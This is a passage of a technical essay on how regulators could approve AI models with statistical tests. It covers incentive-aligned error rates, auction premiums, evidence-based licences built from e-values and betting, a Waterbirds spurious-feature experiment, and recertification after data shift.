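Hossain and colleagues also count it as an error when a good product never reaches the market because its provider didn't apply. Lowering α below the critical value prevents no further wrongful approvals, since providers of bad products already don't apply, but it can keep out more good products. The best α is therefore at least as high as the critical value. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) similarly argues that α shouldn't be much stricter than the incentives require.

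When α rises, providers whose products are only slightly better than the standard start to apply, and many of them fail. The rejection rate among good applicants can therefore go up even though a larger share of all good products gets approved. A regulator that looks only at applicants could miss this increase in approvals.

Using public data on drug costs and revenues, Hossain and colleagues conclude that an α of 5% is about right for drugs with typical revenue. But by their own figures, the right value varies widely. The median fixed cost of a cardiovascular drug is $141 million, and revenue ranges from $1 billion to $10 billion. Counting only fixed costs, the critical value would be 14% for the lowest revenue and 1.4% for the highest. They also compare their results with the 5% threshold for one trial, though they describe the FDA's usual standard as two successful trials. A placebo's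 chance of passing both is far below 5%, so the agreement with FDA practice is weaker than it seems.

Neither study uses data on AI products, whose testing costs and revenues may be very different.

### A test that drives good providers away

An appendix by Singh and colleagues simulates both conditions for a regulator that wants to know whether a linear model uses a sensitive attribute. A compliant model uses only the permitted features, and a non-compliant one uses the attribute as well. The test measures how far the model's estimated coefficients are from the true ones. The scaled error follows a chi-squared distribution, whose shape depends on the number of features, and tends to be larger when the model uses one more. The regulator approves a model if its error fits the smaller number of features better. (As printed, the appendix's rule approves models with *large* errors, which must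 be a slip, because it would favour the providers it is meant to exclude.)

With C/R set at 0.15, every non-compliant provider applies when α is above 15%, and a share α of them wins approval. When α is so low that the test's power falls below 15%, no compliant provider applies either.

With five permitted features, an α of 8% gives a power of about 15%, and an α of 15% gives about 25%. The test attracts only compliant providers when α is between 8% and 15%, and even at 15% it rejects three quarters of them. Setting α equal to C/R attracts only compliant providers for any test whose power exceeds α, but it doesn't make a weak test accurate.

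This test is weak by design. The scaled error has the same distribution however much data the regulator collects, so a larger sample doesn't help. The regulator would also need to know the true coefficients. If the regulator could submit inputs to the model, a counterfactual edit would be a better test. In a linear model, a single edit to the sensitive attribute would show whether the model uses that attribute directly.

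### Rewarding the better of two models

A pass mark gives providers no reason to do better than the minimum. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a competition. The regulator rejects every model below a threshold, pairs the remaining models at random, and gives the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster review. The paper calls this an all-pay auction because the losers don't get back what they spent on compliance.

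If meeting the threshold costs p and a provider values the premium at v, its best strategy is to spend

p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where F(z) is the share of rivals that value the premium at less than z. Suppose p is $20 million and rivals' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10 million. A provider that values the premium at $8 million beats 80% of them, so the premium is worth $6.4 million to it on average. It should spend $3.2 million of that on exceeding the threshold and can expect to keep the other $3.2 million. It would therefore apply even if approval alone were worth only $17 million, which is less than the cost of meeting the threshold.

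In simulations, the auction raised participation by up to about 15% and compliance spending by up to about 20%, compared with a threshold alone. These gains depend on the assumed distributions of how much providers value approval and the premium.

The scheme also assumes that spending more always produces a more compliant model. To support this assumption, Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict gender from photographs of faces. As the minority group's share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of the difference in error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. But reliance on a spurious feature needn't follow spending so closely. For example, the language models that D'Amour and colleagues trained cost the same to produce but differed in their reliance on gender.

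The auction doesn't solve the problem of wrongful approval, because Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator measures compliance without sampling error, so no bad provider can pass by luck. With a finite test set, some bad providers would pass by luck, and the premium would give them more reason to try. If a $10 million premium raised the most a provider could win from $100 million to $110 million, the regulator would need an α of 1.8% to guarantee that a provider couldn't profit from submitting a bad model.

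### Providers who don't know, and harm they don't pay for

A provider may not know that its model relies on a spurious feature. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its model meets the requirement. If the power is 80%, α is 2% and R is $100 million, it expects to earn

(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) × $100 million = $9.8 million,

so it applies and pays the $2 million fee. If many providers are in this position and their estimates are right, about 18% of the approved models will be bad. No value of α would deter these providers without also making the test nearly impossible for good models to pass. A lower α still helps by rejecting more of the bad models that they submit.

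Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know how well a drug works. They still argue that α should be no higher than C/R, because companies have many abandoned drugs that they could submit if bad products were profitable. A provider with many discarded versions of a classifier could do the same.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models a developer that starts out unsure of its product's quality and updates its belief after each trial, while the regulator pays part of the cost. Such a subsidy could help a small company gather evidence about a good model, but it also makes testing cheaper for a provider that knows its model is bad. If the regulator paid half of a $2 million test, α would have to fall from 2% to 1% to deter such a provider.

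Bates and colleagues prove that an incentive-aligned test still deters risk-averse providers that have bad models. It may also deter some that have good models. The proof doesn't cover providers that seek risk. A start-up about to run out of money, for example, might apply despite a negative expected return, because a small chance of approval could be its only way to survive.

The condition αR > C also leaves out what a provider might have to pay if its model does harm. If an approved bad model costs its provider H on average in lawsuits and lost business, applying pays only when α(R − H) > C. With H at $50 million and the other figures unchanged, an α of 4% would be low enough that applying wouldn't pay. Hossain and colleagues make a related argument that a very profitable drug is unlikely to keep earning so much if it is ineffective, because doctors and regulators would find out.

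That protection is weaker for a classifier that relies on a spurious feature, because doctors may not notice its mistakes. Even after someone discovers the harm, several parties may share the liability, including the model's designer, its data suppliers and the hospital that used it. A provider that expects to pay only a small part of the damages has nearly as much reason to submit a bad model as one that expects to pay nothing.

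## A 2026 proposal for licences whose value depends on test evidence

With a pass mark, every approved provider gets the same reward, however narrowly its model passed. Singh and colleagues' proposal, released in March 2026 and revised in July, makes the reward depend on the evidence. The provider pays a fee C, picks a licence from the regulator's published menu, and then submits its model to the test. The licence is a function π that converts the test result z into the amount the provider may earn, from zero to a cap R. Regulators don't normally set a company's revenue, so in practice they would control something that limits it, such as the number of hospitals that may use the model.

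The regulator in this proposal can only query the model, so the requirement has to be about test results rather than the model's internals. Singh and colleagues describe each model by its evidence distribution P, which gives the probability of each test result the model could produce. They assume that the provider knows P and the regulator doesn't. The requirement divides all possible evidence distributions into a compliant set and a non-compliant set.

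A good menu has to satisfy two conditions. Obedience, which Bates and colleagues call incentive alignment, means that no licence on the menu lets a non-compliant provider expect more than its fee:

E_P[π(z)] ≤ C for every non-compliant P and every π on the menu.

Feasibility means that every compliant provider can find at least one licence with E_P[π(z)] > C.

Suppose the regulator requires accuracy above 85% and tests the model on a single image. With a fee of C = 15 and with R = 250, the values in one of the paper's experiments, the regulator could offer a licence that pays 17.65 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A provider whose model is right 85% of the time would expect to receive 15, which equals the fee. The expected payment is 14.1 for an 80% model and 16.2 for a 92% model, so only the provider of the 92% model can expect to gain by applying.

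### Why the non-compliant set has to be convex

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the non-compliant set is a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

The proof that convexity is necessary takes a few lines. Let P₁ and P₂ be non-compliant, and let a provider produce evidence from P₁ with probability w and from P₂ otherwise. For any licence π, the expected payment is

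E_mix[π] = w E_P₁[π] + (1 − w) E_P₂[π] ≤ wC + (1 − w)C = C.

The equality holds because an expectation is a sum of payments weighted by their probabilities, so mixing the probabilities mixes the expectations in the same proportions. So no licence gives the mixture an expected payment of more than C. If the regulator classed the mixture as compliant, feasibility would fail.

The word "closed" matters for a model exactly at the threshold. If the expected payment is at most C for every model below 85%, it is also at most C for a model at exactly 85%, because the expected payment doesn't jump there. The regulator therefore has to class that model as non-compliant, so the requirement is "above 85%" rather than "at least 85%".

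Conversely, suppose the non-compliant set is closed and convex. Then for any compliant distribution Q, there is a score h whose average is above some level μ under Q and at most μ under every non-compliant distribution. On average, the licence C + α(h − μ) pays a provider with distribution Q more than C and pays non-compliant providers at most C. A small enough α keeps the payments between 0 and R. The licence for one image was built this way, with h equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, μ = 0.85 and α = 17.65.

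A requirement of the form "measure above threshold" is enforceable at every threshold only if a mixture never scores higher than the better of its two parts. Average accuracy meets this condition, but worst-group accuracy doesn't. The March version listed worst-case performance across subgroups among the measures that meet it. Singh and colleagues reversed this in July and gave worst-group accuracy as an example of a requirement that providers can game by randomising.

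### Two failing models and their mixture

Suppose a model must be right more than 70% of the time in each of two groups. Model A scores 95% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, and model B the reverse, so both fail. A provider that tosses a fair coin for each image, and uses A for heads and B for tails, gets 77.5% in both groups. If the test is one image, equally likely to come from either group, the evidence distributions are:

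| Result | Model A | Model B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, right | 47.5% | 30% | 38.75% |
| Group 1, wrong | 2.5% | 20% | 11.25% |
| Group 2, right | 30% | 47.5% | 38.75% |
| Group 2, wrong | 20% | 2.5% | 11.25% |

A licence here is a list of four payments. For any such list, the mixture's expected payment is the average of A's and B's, so if neither A's nor B's expected payment is above C, the mixture's can't be either.

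Singh and colleagues regard such a provider as bypassing the rule, because it gets a licence without improving either model. That judgement is too harsh if the provider tosses the coin separately for each patient. Every patient in both groups then has a 77.5% chance of a correct answer, as the rule required. Patients in group 1 would be better off with A and patients in group 2 with B, but the rule didn't require the provider to use the best available model.

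A provider does evade the rule if it tosses the coin once and then deploys whichever model came up. One of the groups then gets 60% accuracy for as long as the model is in use. The expected accuracy before the toss is still 77.5% in both groups, but neither group gets that accuracy from the deployed model.

The verdict also changes if the requirement concerns reliance on a cue. Suppose a provider tosses a fair coin to choose between two classifiers, one that labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water and one that does so whenever it is land. The mixture is right half the time on every kind of image, so its accuracy doesn't vary with the background, yet every answer depends on the background. A regulator could often detect this by submitting the same image several times. If the two classifiers give different answers for the image and the provider tosses the coin again for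 each query, ten queries will all get the same answer only 0.2% of the time.

### Longer tests can separate the mixture

A test with one image can't distinguish the two kinds of coin toss, but one with more images can. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) examines when a useful test exists, meaning one that is always more likely to accept a good source than a bad one. Lucien Le Cam had already shown that, under a technical condition, such a test exists exactly when the mixtures of good sources stay some distance away from the mixtures of bad ones. The paper extends his result to cases where the condition fails.

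They also give an example in which a tester needs two observations to distinguish two kinds of source. One kind always returns the same unknown number between 0 and 1, and the other returns a new random number each time. The tester can't tell from a single number which kind produced it, but with two numbers only has to check whether they are equal.

The same thing happens with A and B. Suppose the test has one image from each group, and the licence pays 100 if the model gets both right. The expected payment is 0.95 × 0.60 × 100 = 57 for either A or B, and 0.775² × 100, or about 60.1, for the mixture with a fresh toss for each image. With a fee of 58, only the mixture's provider would apply. This licence is too crude to use, since the expected payment would be 70 for a model with 70% accuracy in one group and 100% in the other. A longer test removes that problem.

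Suppose the test uses 400 images from each group and requires at least 300 correct answers in both. A model with accuracy of 70% or less in either group passes at most about 1.6% of the time. If the fee is $2 million and approval is worth $100 million, the provider of such a model loses money on average. The fresh-toss mixture passes about 80% of the time. A provider that instead tosses once, before the test, submits either A or B and almost always fails.

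This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a profitable licence for *every* compliant distribution over the evidence, including those in which the answers depend on one another. If the regulator considers only systems that treat each image independently, a rule about the worst group can work well even though its non-compliant set isn't convex. The rule still keeps out some compliant models near the threshold. For example, a model that scores 71% in both groups would pass this test only about 0.2% of the time.

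An experiment by Singh and colleagues illustrates the same point. They forbid three distributions over three outcomes, with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in different orders. A provider that picks one of the three at random for each example produces every outcome a third of the time. A regulator that tests the evidence against each forbidden distribution separately grants the licence, because the mixture fits none of them. Singh and colleagues present this as a failure. But if the regulator divides the likelihood of the whole record under the mixture by the largest of its likelihoods under the three forbidden distributions, a provider that uses only one of the three cannot expect a profit. Whether licensing the mixture is a mistake depends on why the regulator banned the three distributions.

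### Two ways to repair a requirement

The July revision offers two remedies for requirements that aren't convex. The first replaces the non-compliant set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, which bans all the mixtures as well. Singh and colleagues show that this doesn't change which licences are obedient, since a licence that holds A and B to C already holds their mixtures to C. But the replacement disadvantages compliant providers whose evidence looks like a mixture of non-compliant models.

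Using the convex hull can distort the rule considerably. In the example with two groups and one test image, the hull contains every model whose two accuracies add up to 170% or less, so the requirement changes from "above 70% in each group" to "above 85% on average over the two groups". A model with 80% in both groups now fails, while one with 71% and 100% passes, even though the rule was meant to protect the worst-off group. The rule gets stricter with more groups, because their error rates must add up to less than 30 points. With four groups, a model with 92% accuracy in each would fail.

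The second remedy, used in the fairness experiment, is to choose a different measure that is convex and close to what the regulator cares about. In that experiment, the rates of positive predictions in two groups must differ by less than 0.6. This isn't convex, because one model may favour the first group and another the second, and a mixture of the two may favour neither. The test therefore draws one person from each group and records whether the two predictions differ. The probability that they differ is at least as large as the gap between the rates, so a threshold of 0.6 on the new measure excludes every unfair model.

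The measure also excludes some fair models. If the two groups have rates of 10% and 65%, the gap is 0.55, which complies, but the predictions for one person from each group differ 62% of the time. A stricter limit makes the problem much worse. If both groups have a rate of 50%, there is no gap, but two randomly chosen people get different predictions half the time. A regulator that used this measure to require gaps below 0.1 would therefore ban a model with no gap.

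### A licence built from bets

A provider that knows its model's evidence distribution and cares only about expected profit would choose an all-or-nothing licence, like the pass-or-fail test that Bates and colleagues derived. Licences with intermediate values suit providers that are less sure of their models. Singh and colleagues assume that such a provider maximises the expected logarithm of its earnings. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the provider avoids any licence that could leave it with nothing.

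They build a practical licence of this kind by treating the test as a series of bets. Earnings start at C. For each example, the provider chooses a stake λ before seeing the result, and the regulator multiplies the earnings by

1 + λ(h − τ),

where h is the score on that example and τ is the threshold. The final amount can't exceed R. For a requirement on accuracy, h is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.85, a right answer multiplies the earnings by 1.075 and a wrong one by 0.575.

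If the model's true accuracy is p, the expected multiplier is 1 + λ(p − τ). This is at most 1 for a non-compliant model, whatever λ the provider picks, even if it changes λ in response to earlier results. For a model with 80% accuracy and λ = 0.5, the licence's expected value falls by 2.5% per example, from 15 to about 1.2 after 100 examples.

A compliant model's earnings tend to grow. At 92% accuracy, the average logarithm of the multiplier is

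0.92 × ln 1.075 + 0.08 × ln 0.575 ≈ 0.0223.

Going from 15 to 250 takes a total of ln(250/15) ≈ 2.81, so the licence typically reaches the cap after about 126 examples.

The stake matters a good deal. At λ = 0.5, an 88% model typically loses money even though it complies and its expected multiplier is above 1, because a few wrong answers wipe out many small gains. The stake with the fastest typical growth is (p − τ)/(τ(1 − τ)). For a threshold of 85%, it gives:

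| True accuracy | Best stake λ | Examples typically needed to go from 15 to 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.08 | 7,000 |
| 88% | 0.24 | 750 |
| 92% | 0.55 | 125 |
| 95% | 0.78 | 55 |

The all-or-nothing licence is one extreme of the betting licence, in which the provider bets the largest stake allowed, 1/0.85 or about 1.18. At that stake, one wrong answer reduces the earnings to zero, and the provider needs 18 right answers in a row to reach the cap. A model with 92% accuracy has a 22% chance of doing so, which gives an expected payment of about 56. With 85% accuracy, the chance is 5.4% and the expected payment is 13.4, less than the fee.

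Dividing any obedient licence by the fee, C, gives an e-value, which is a quantity that averages at most 1 for every non-compliant model. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) includes menus of licences among its applications. Bates and colleagues recommend that the regulator offer every e-value multiplied by the fee, because it then doesn't have to know how much each provider could earn. With a fee of $2 million, a provider in a $100 million market would choose a test with a wrongful approval rate of 2%, and one in a $20 million market would choose 10%. In both cases, a non-compliant model would earn the provider no more than the fee on average.

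A non-compliant provider can still reach the cap by luck. The chance that its multiplier ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a, so its chance of reaching the cap is at most 15/250, or 6%. Chugg and colleagues use the same bound to let the regulator pay in stages. The regulator promises to pay r_j when the multiplier first reaches a level a_j, and keeps the sum of r_j/a_j at or below C. With a fee of 15, it could pay 30 at a multiplier of 4 and another 75 at a multiplier of 10, since 30/4 + 75/10 = 15. The provider keeps the first payment even if later evidence is bad. This would suit a product that is introduced in a few hospitals before it is used in many.

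Obedience limits a bad provider's profit, but it doesn't prevent the model from being used on patients. If a model that is 80% accurate gets 17 of its first 20 answers right and λ = 0.5, its licence is still worth 9.8. The provider has lost money but can still sell a faulty product to a few hospitals. A regulator could cancel every licence whose final value is below some minimum. This would preserve obedience, since lowering payments never breaks it, but it would also reduce what compliant providers with unlucky results receive.

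### The Waterbirds experiment

Singh and colleagues applied the framework to reliance on the background in Waterbirds. They trained two ResNet-50 networks, one in the ordinary way and one with Group DRO, and treated the first as non-compliant and the second as compliant. The non-compliant set was

{ε P_ordinary + (1 − ε) P_random : 0 ≤ ε ≤ 1},

where P_ordinary comes from the ordinarily trained model and P_random from guessing. This is a line segment between two distributions, so it is closed and convex.

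Instead of the betting formula, they used the best licence for a provider that maximises expected log earnings. For n examples it is

π = min{C × Π Q(zᵢ)/P*(zᵢ), R},

where Q is the provider's distribution and P* is the non-compliant distribution most similar to it. Suppose Q gives a result a probability of 90% and P* gives it 30%. That result then triples the licence.

The experiment had 30 runs, and the first 300 examples served only to estimate P*. After that, the Group DRO model's licence grew exponentially to the cap of 250, while the ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee of 15. Singh and colleagues also compared the two licences on 100 random test images. The values were about the same where the background matched the bird, and nearly all of the Group DRO licence's advantage came from images where it didn't, such as waterbirds on land, which test whether a model relies on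 the background.

But the ordinary model was certain to be non-compliant, because the regulator had used that same model to define the set. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to a different model that relies on the background.

### Models that fall outside the line

Suppose the evidence for each test image is its group and whether the model classified it correctly. Suppose also that the ordinary model scores 99.6% on landbirds on land, 79% on landbirds on water, 60% on waterbirds on land and 95% on waterbirds on water, which is typical of ordinary training. Mixing in random guesses moves each accuracy the same fraction of the way to 50%. At ε = 0.5, the accuracies are 74.8%, 64.5%, 55% and 72.5%. Any model whose accuracies don't follow this pattern lies outside the set and counts as compliant.

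The most extreme case is a classifier that uses only the background. It scores 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%, which no value of ε can produce. Because it counts as compliant, feasibility guarantees it a profitable licence. One such licence pays 60 whenever the model is *wrong* about an image whose background disagrees with the bird. Half of the test images are of this kind. A random guesser is wrong about half of them, so its expected payment is 0.25 × 60 = 15, while the ordinary model's is about 7.6. The background classifier is wrong about all of them, so its expected payment is 30. With the likelihood-ratio licence above, it would typically reach the cap after about five images.

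Banning licences that reward mistakes doesn't solve the problem. A licence could pay 142 for every correctly classified waterbird on water and nothing for anything else. These are 11% of the test images, and the ordinary model gets 95% of them right, so its expected payout is slightly less than 15. The background classifier gets all of them right, which raises the expected payout to 15.7.

Even another copy of the ordinary model would qualify. Suppose a copy with a different random seed scores 75% on landbirds on water, 65% on waterbirds on land, and the same as the original on the other groups. It relies on the background about as much as the original does, but it isn't on the line. If its provider knows these scores, its licence typically reaches the cap after about 1,200 images.

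The problem is that the regulator listed too few models, not that the theorem is flawed. The mechanism excludes exactly the models that the regulator listed. Singh and colleagues warn in general terms that a badly chosen set could end up "lending false legitimacy to weak compliance standards". Their own Waterbirds set would do this if a regulator used it outside a demonstration.

Adding more bad models to the set helps only with similar models. A regulator could instead define non-compliance by results, such as accuracy of 85% or less on mismatched images, where the background does not match the bird. This set is convex and includes models nobody has trained yet. In the betting licence with λ = 0.5, the background classifier would lose 42.5% of its remaining earnings on every mismatched image. The ordinary model, with about 75% accuracy on these images, would also lose money in expectation.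 Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for Group DRO. A model with that accuracy on mismatched images would typically reach the cap after about 150 of them.

A model can still do well on average over the mismatched images while doing badly on one group. More than three quarters of the mismatched images in the test set are landbirds on water, so a model with 90% accuracy on those and 68% on waterbirds on land would narrowly pass. The regulator could run a separate series of bets for each group and base the licence on the lowest multiplier. A non-compliant model has at least one group whose multiplier averages 1 or less, and the lowest multiplier can't be higher than that group's, so the licence is obedient. Like the pass mark of 300 in each group, this assumes that the model treats each image independently.

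Like any comparison of groups, these alternatives test only for reliance on cues the regulator has named, so a model that relied on a watermark instead of the background could still get a full licence.

### Estimating the nearest non-compliant distribution

Another weakness of the likelihood-ratio licence is that its guarantee depends on P*, which Singh and colleagues define as the member of the non-compliant set closest to the provider's true distribution. The regulator doesn't know that distribution. The proof of obedience uses this definition because a non-compliant provider's closest member is its own distribution, so no licence of this form can pay it more than C on average.

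A mistake in P* can make a non-compliant model profitable. Suppose the requirement is again an accuracy above 85%, and a provider claims 92%. The closest non-compliant accuracy is 85%, so a right answer multiplies the licence's value by 0.92/0.85 and a wrong one by 0.08/0.15. If the model's true accuracy is 85%, the provider breaks even in expectation. But if the regulator mistakenly sets the closest non-compliant accuracy at 80%, the multipliers become 1.15 and 0.40, and the same model's licence grows in expected value by 3.75% per example. After ten examples, a licence bought for a fee of 15 has an expected value of about 21.7.

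The Waterbirds experiment used 300 examples, which is few enough for such errors to occur. If they are a random sample of the test set, only about 33 are waterbirds on land, and the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 60% in that group is about ±17 percentage points.

It is safer to calculate P* before the test begins, from the distribution that the provider *claims* to have. If the set of non-compliant distributions is convex and the regulator finds the exact closest member, the ratio Q/P* averages at most 1 under every distribution in the set, whether or not the claim is true. A provider that claims 92% for an 80% model would lose about 2.7% per example in expectation, so the loss from a false claim would fall on the provider rather than the regulator.

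This calculation is easy for a line of mixtures, since the regulator has to find only one number, ε. It may be infeasible for a set defined by a fairness rule or a limit on risk, so Singh and colleagues also offer the betting licence, which needs only the score h and the threshold τ. In their fairness experiment, compliant providers reached a good licence more slowly with the betting licence than with a regulator that could calculate P*.

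### Providers that don't fit the theory

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume providers maximise expected utility. Real providers may misjudge their models or coordinate with one another. The guarantees also hold only on average, before the test is run, so a particular bad provider could still make money.

Feasibility brings compliant providers into the market but doesn't give them a reason to improve further. A licence that pays more for smaller losses, where a loss measures how bad an individual answer is, won't necessarily reward better models, although an appendix to the March version argues that it will. Suppose a licence pays 100 for a loss of 0, 10 for a loss of 0.4 and nothing for a loss of 1. A model with a loss of 0.4 on every image has an expected payout of 10. A model with no loss on half the images and a loss of 1 on the other half has a higher average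 loss, 0.5, but an expected payout of 50. A classifier that uses only the background has this pattern of losses on the Waterbirds test set, so a licence can favour it over a steadier model, depending on how the payout varies with loss.

The July revision also warns that putting the burden of proof on providers may raise the cost of entry and strengthen companies that already dominate the market. Under the betting licence, an 88% model needs about 750 examples. If they must come from a group that makes up 1% of patients, finding them could mean searching about 75,000 patients' records.

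## What happens to the evidence when the data change after approval

A licence rests on test results from particular patients, hospitals and scanners, all of which can change while the model stays the same. If only the proportions of the groups in the test have changed, a regulator can correct for this using the original results. If the relation between images and labels has changed within a group, or a cue has appeared that the test did not cover, the regulator has to notice the change first and then needs new data.

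### The same groups in new proportions

Suppose a model is right about 97% of the images where the cue and the label agree, and 70% of those where they disagree. If a is the share of images where they agree, the model's overall accuracy is

0.97a + 0.70(1 − a).

The model's overall accuracy is about 96% when the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of images, 84% when it agrees in 50%, and 75% when it agrees in 20%. The model still gives each image the same answer, and only the mix of images changes. If the licence requires an overall accuracy above 85%, the model stops complying when the share of images in which the feature agrees with the label falls to about 56%.

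Statisticians call this correction reweighting, because each group's accuracy is weighted by the group's share of the new data. The reweighted estimate is imprecise if the original test had few examples from a group that has grown. Suppose the test had 950 agreeing images and 50 disagreeing ones, and the 95% confidence interval for overall accuracy was about ±1.2 percentage points. After reweighting to an agreeing share of 20%, the interval is about ±10 points, because 80% of the weight now falls on the 50 disagreeing images. With 500 images of each kind, it would be ±3.2 points. A regulator that expects the mix to change should therefore ask for a test set with equal numbers of each kind, even if the images from the first patients will not be evenly split.

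The regulator also needs the new proportions, which depend on the true labels, but it can sometimes estimate them from the model's answers. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of arthritis cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and it now flags 34% of all patients. If p is the share who have arthritis, then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.34, so p is 30%. This works only if the detection and false-alarm rates have not changed. For a model that relies on a hospital's tag, the regulator would have to do the calculation separately for each tag, because both rates depend on the tag.

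A requirement on worst-group accuracy avoids the problem. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The model in the example will therefore be right at least 70% of the time in any mix of groups, including one where the cue always disagrees with the label.

### Changes that the group results cannot predict

That floor of 70% holds only while the accuracy within each group stays the same. Suppose the worst group consists of arthritis patients at one hospital, and the hospital starts to count milder wear as arthritis. If a fifth of the group are now mild cases and the model detects only 20% of them, accuracy in the group falls to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, even though the X-rays arriving at the hospital may look the same as before.

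A cue that first appears after approval can also lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner that leaves a bright border around its images, and the model learned from its training data to associate such borders with healthy patients. No test image had a border, so the test results don't show how the model responds to one. If the border appears on 30% of the images in the worst-performing group, and the model classifies 20% of those and 70% of the rest correctly, accuracy in that group falls from 70% to 55%.

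Moving a model to another hospital can bring all of these changes at once, as it did for the pneumonia classifiers.

### Guarantees for all data within a set distance

Some guarantees cover changes that nobody has named, as long as the new data are close enough to the test data. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure closeness by the Hellinger distance H. If the test data contain each kind of image i with probability pᵢ, and the new data contain it with probability qᵢ, then

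H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no images in common. If the model's error rate on the test distribution is ε, its error rate on any distribution within a distance ρ is at most

ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√((2 − ρ²)ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε),

provided that ρ² is no more than 1 − √ε. A version for finite samples adds a margin for sampling error. The calculation uses only the model's errors on test data, so a regulator with query access could do it. Weber and colleagues applied it to large image classifiers.

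For the model with accuracies of 97% and 70%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of images where cue and label agree | Actual accuracy | Distance from the test data | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in the test) | 95.7% | 0 | 95.7% |
| 90% | 94.3% | 0.07 | 90.9% |
| 50% | 83.5% | 0.39 | 51.5% |
| 20% | 75.4% | 0.60 | 21% |

The guarantee soon falls far below 70%, the worst-group accuracy, which is a lower bound for every mix. This is because the guarantee covers all distributions at the same distance, including those where the images that became more common are the ones the model gets wrong. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the result conservative for any particular kind of change. If a licence lapsed whenever the guaranteed accuracy fell below 85%, it would lapse when the agreeing share reached 84%, although the model would still be right about 93%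 of the time.

The formula's maximum error rate is much closer to the actual rate when a cue the model relies on becomes misleading. Weber and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which the low digits were green and the high digits red, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a classifier gets every original digit right and every swapped one wrong, and 10% of digits are swapped, its error rate is 10%. The distance between the original and mixed data is then 0.23, and the formula gives a maximum error rate of exactly 10%. The certificates that Weber and colleagues calculated in their experiment were also quite tight.

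At approval, however, nobody can know the Hellinger distance, because the future data do not exist yet. Even once they do, estimating it from unlabelled images remains largely an open problem, according to Weber and colleagues. The distance can also be uninformative. If a hospital starts printing a new tag on every X-ray, the distributions of old and new images do not overlap, so the distance is 1 and there is no guarantee, even for a model that ignores tags.

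Other distances treat a small tag as a small change. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The maximum error on the changed data is the test error plus ρL, where ρ is the distance and L limits how fast the model's loss can change as the input changes. With a test error of 5%, a distance of 0.2 and an L of 0.5, the maximum is 15%. But a classifier that reacts strongly to a small marker, as the COVID-19 classifier did, has a large L, so its guarantee would be weak. The regulator would also need the model's parameters to calculate L.

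The Wasserstein guarantee depends on the relation between inputs and labels staying the same. Gokavarapu and colleagues point out that if this relation can change, the bound needs an extra term that nobody can determine from unlabelled data. For example, if a hospital redefines arthritis, some labels change but the X-rays look the same, so measuring the distance between old and new X-rays cannot reveal the change.

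A regulator could still set a maximum distance instead of predicting how far the data will move, and license the model only for data within that distance. The regulator would then need a way to check that the data have stayed within the limit.

### Recertifying a model after a shift

Some systems answer only when they are confident and pass other cases to a person. When the data shift, developers can make these systems answer less often, which lowers their coverage, the share of requests they answer. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Available Guardrails* with classifiers that sort requests to a digital assistant. The target was 90% precision, meaning that 90% of a system's answers should be right.

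In one simulation, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, and precision fell to 75.3% with the old confidence threshold. Reweighting the calibration data to match the exact new proportions raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A real developer would have only estimates of those proportions. With estimated proportions, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

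Priye and colleagues also simulated a change in the relation between inputs and labels by turning some of the system's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting can't correct for this change, because the requests have the same distribution as before. When they changed 5% of these answers, fresh labels brought precision back to 91.3%, with coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the certification test, so the system could not answer any requests on its own.

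One study tried to detect changes after approval with a monitor that labelled 5% of requests and checked for a problem at 40 points. When a change affected 2.5% of the answers, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe is one request, the monitor labelled about 100 of them, and the change would have added only two or three errors to that sample.

Recertification can also take a lot of labelled data. Suppose a system's answers are wrong 5% of the time, and the developer must show that the error rate is below 10%, with at most a 5% chance of any wrongful certificate. Priye and colleagues calculate that for an 80% chance of success, the developer needs 179 answered examples with one group, or 450 per group with 50 groups. If the error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. After a shift, a developer may therefore be unable to prove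 that a model still complies if its error rate is only just below the limit.

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator that sets a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage, which is the share of requests the system must answer. The operator has labelled examples from the old data and unlabelled ones from the new. Suppose the system could answer at most 60% of the new requests within the error limit. If the operator requires 50%, the slack is 10 percentage points. The number of labelled examples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the slack, so requiring 55%, which halves the slack, would take about four times as many.

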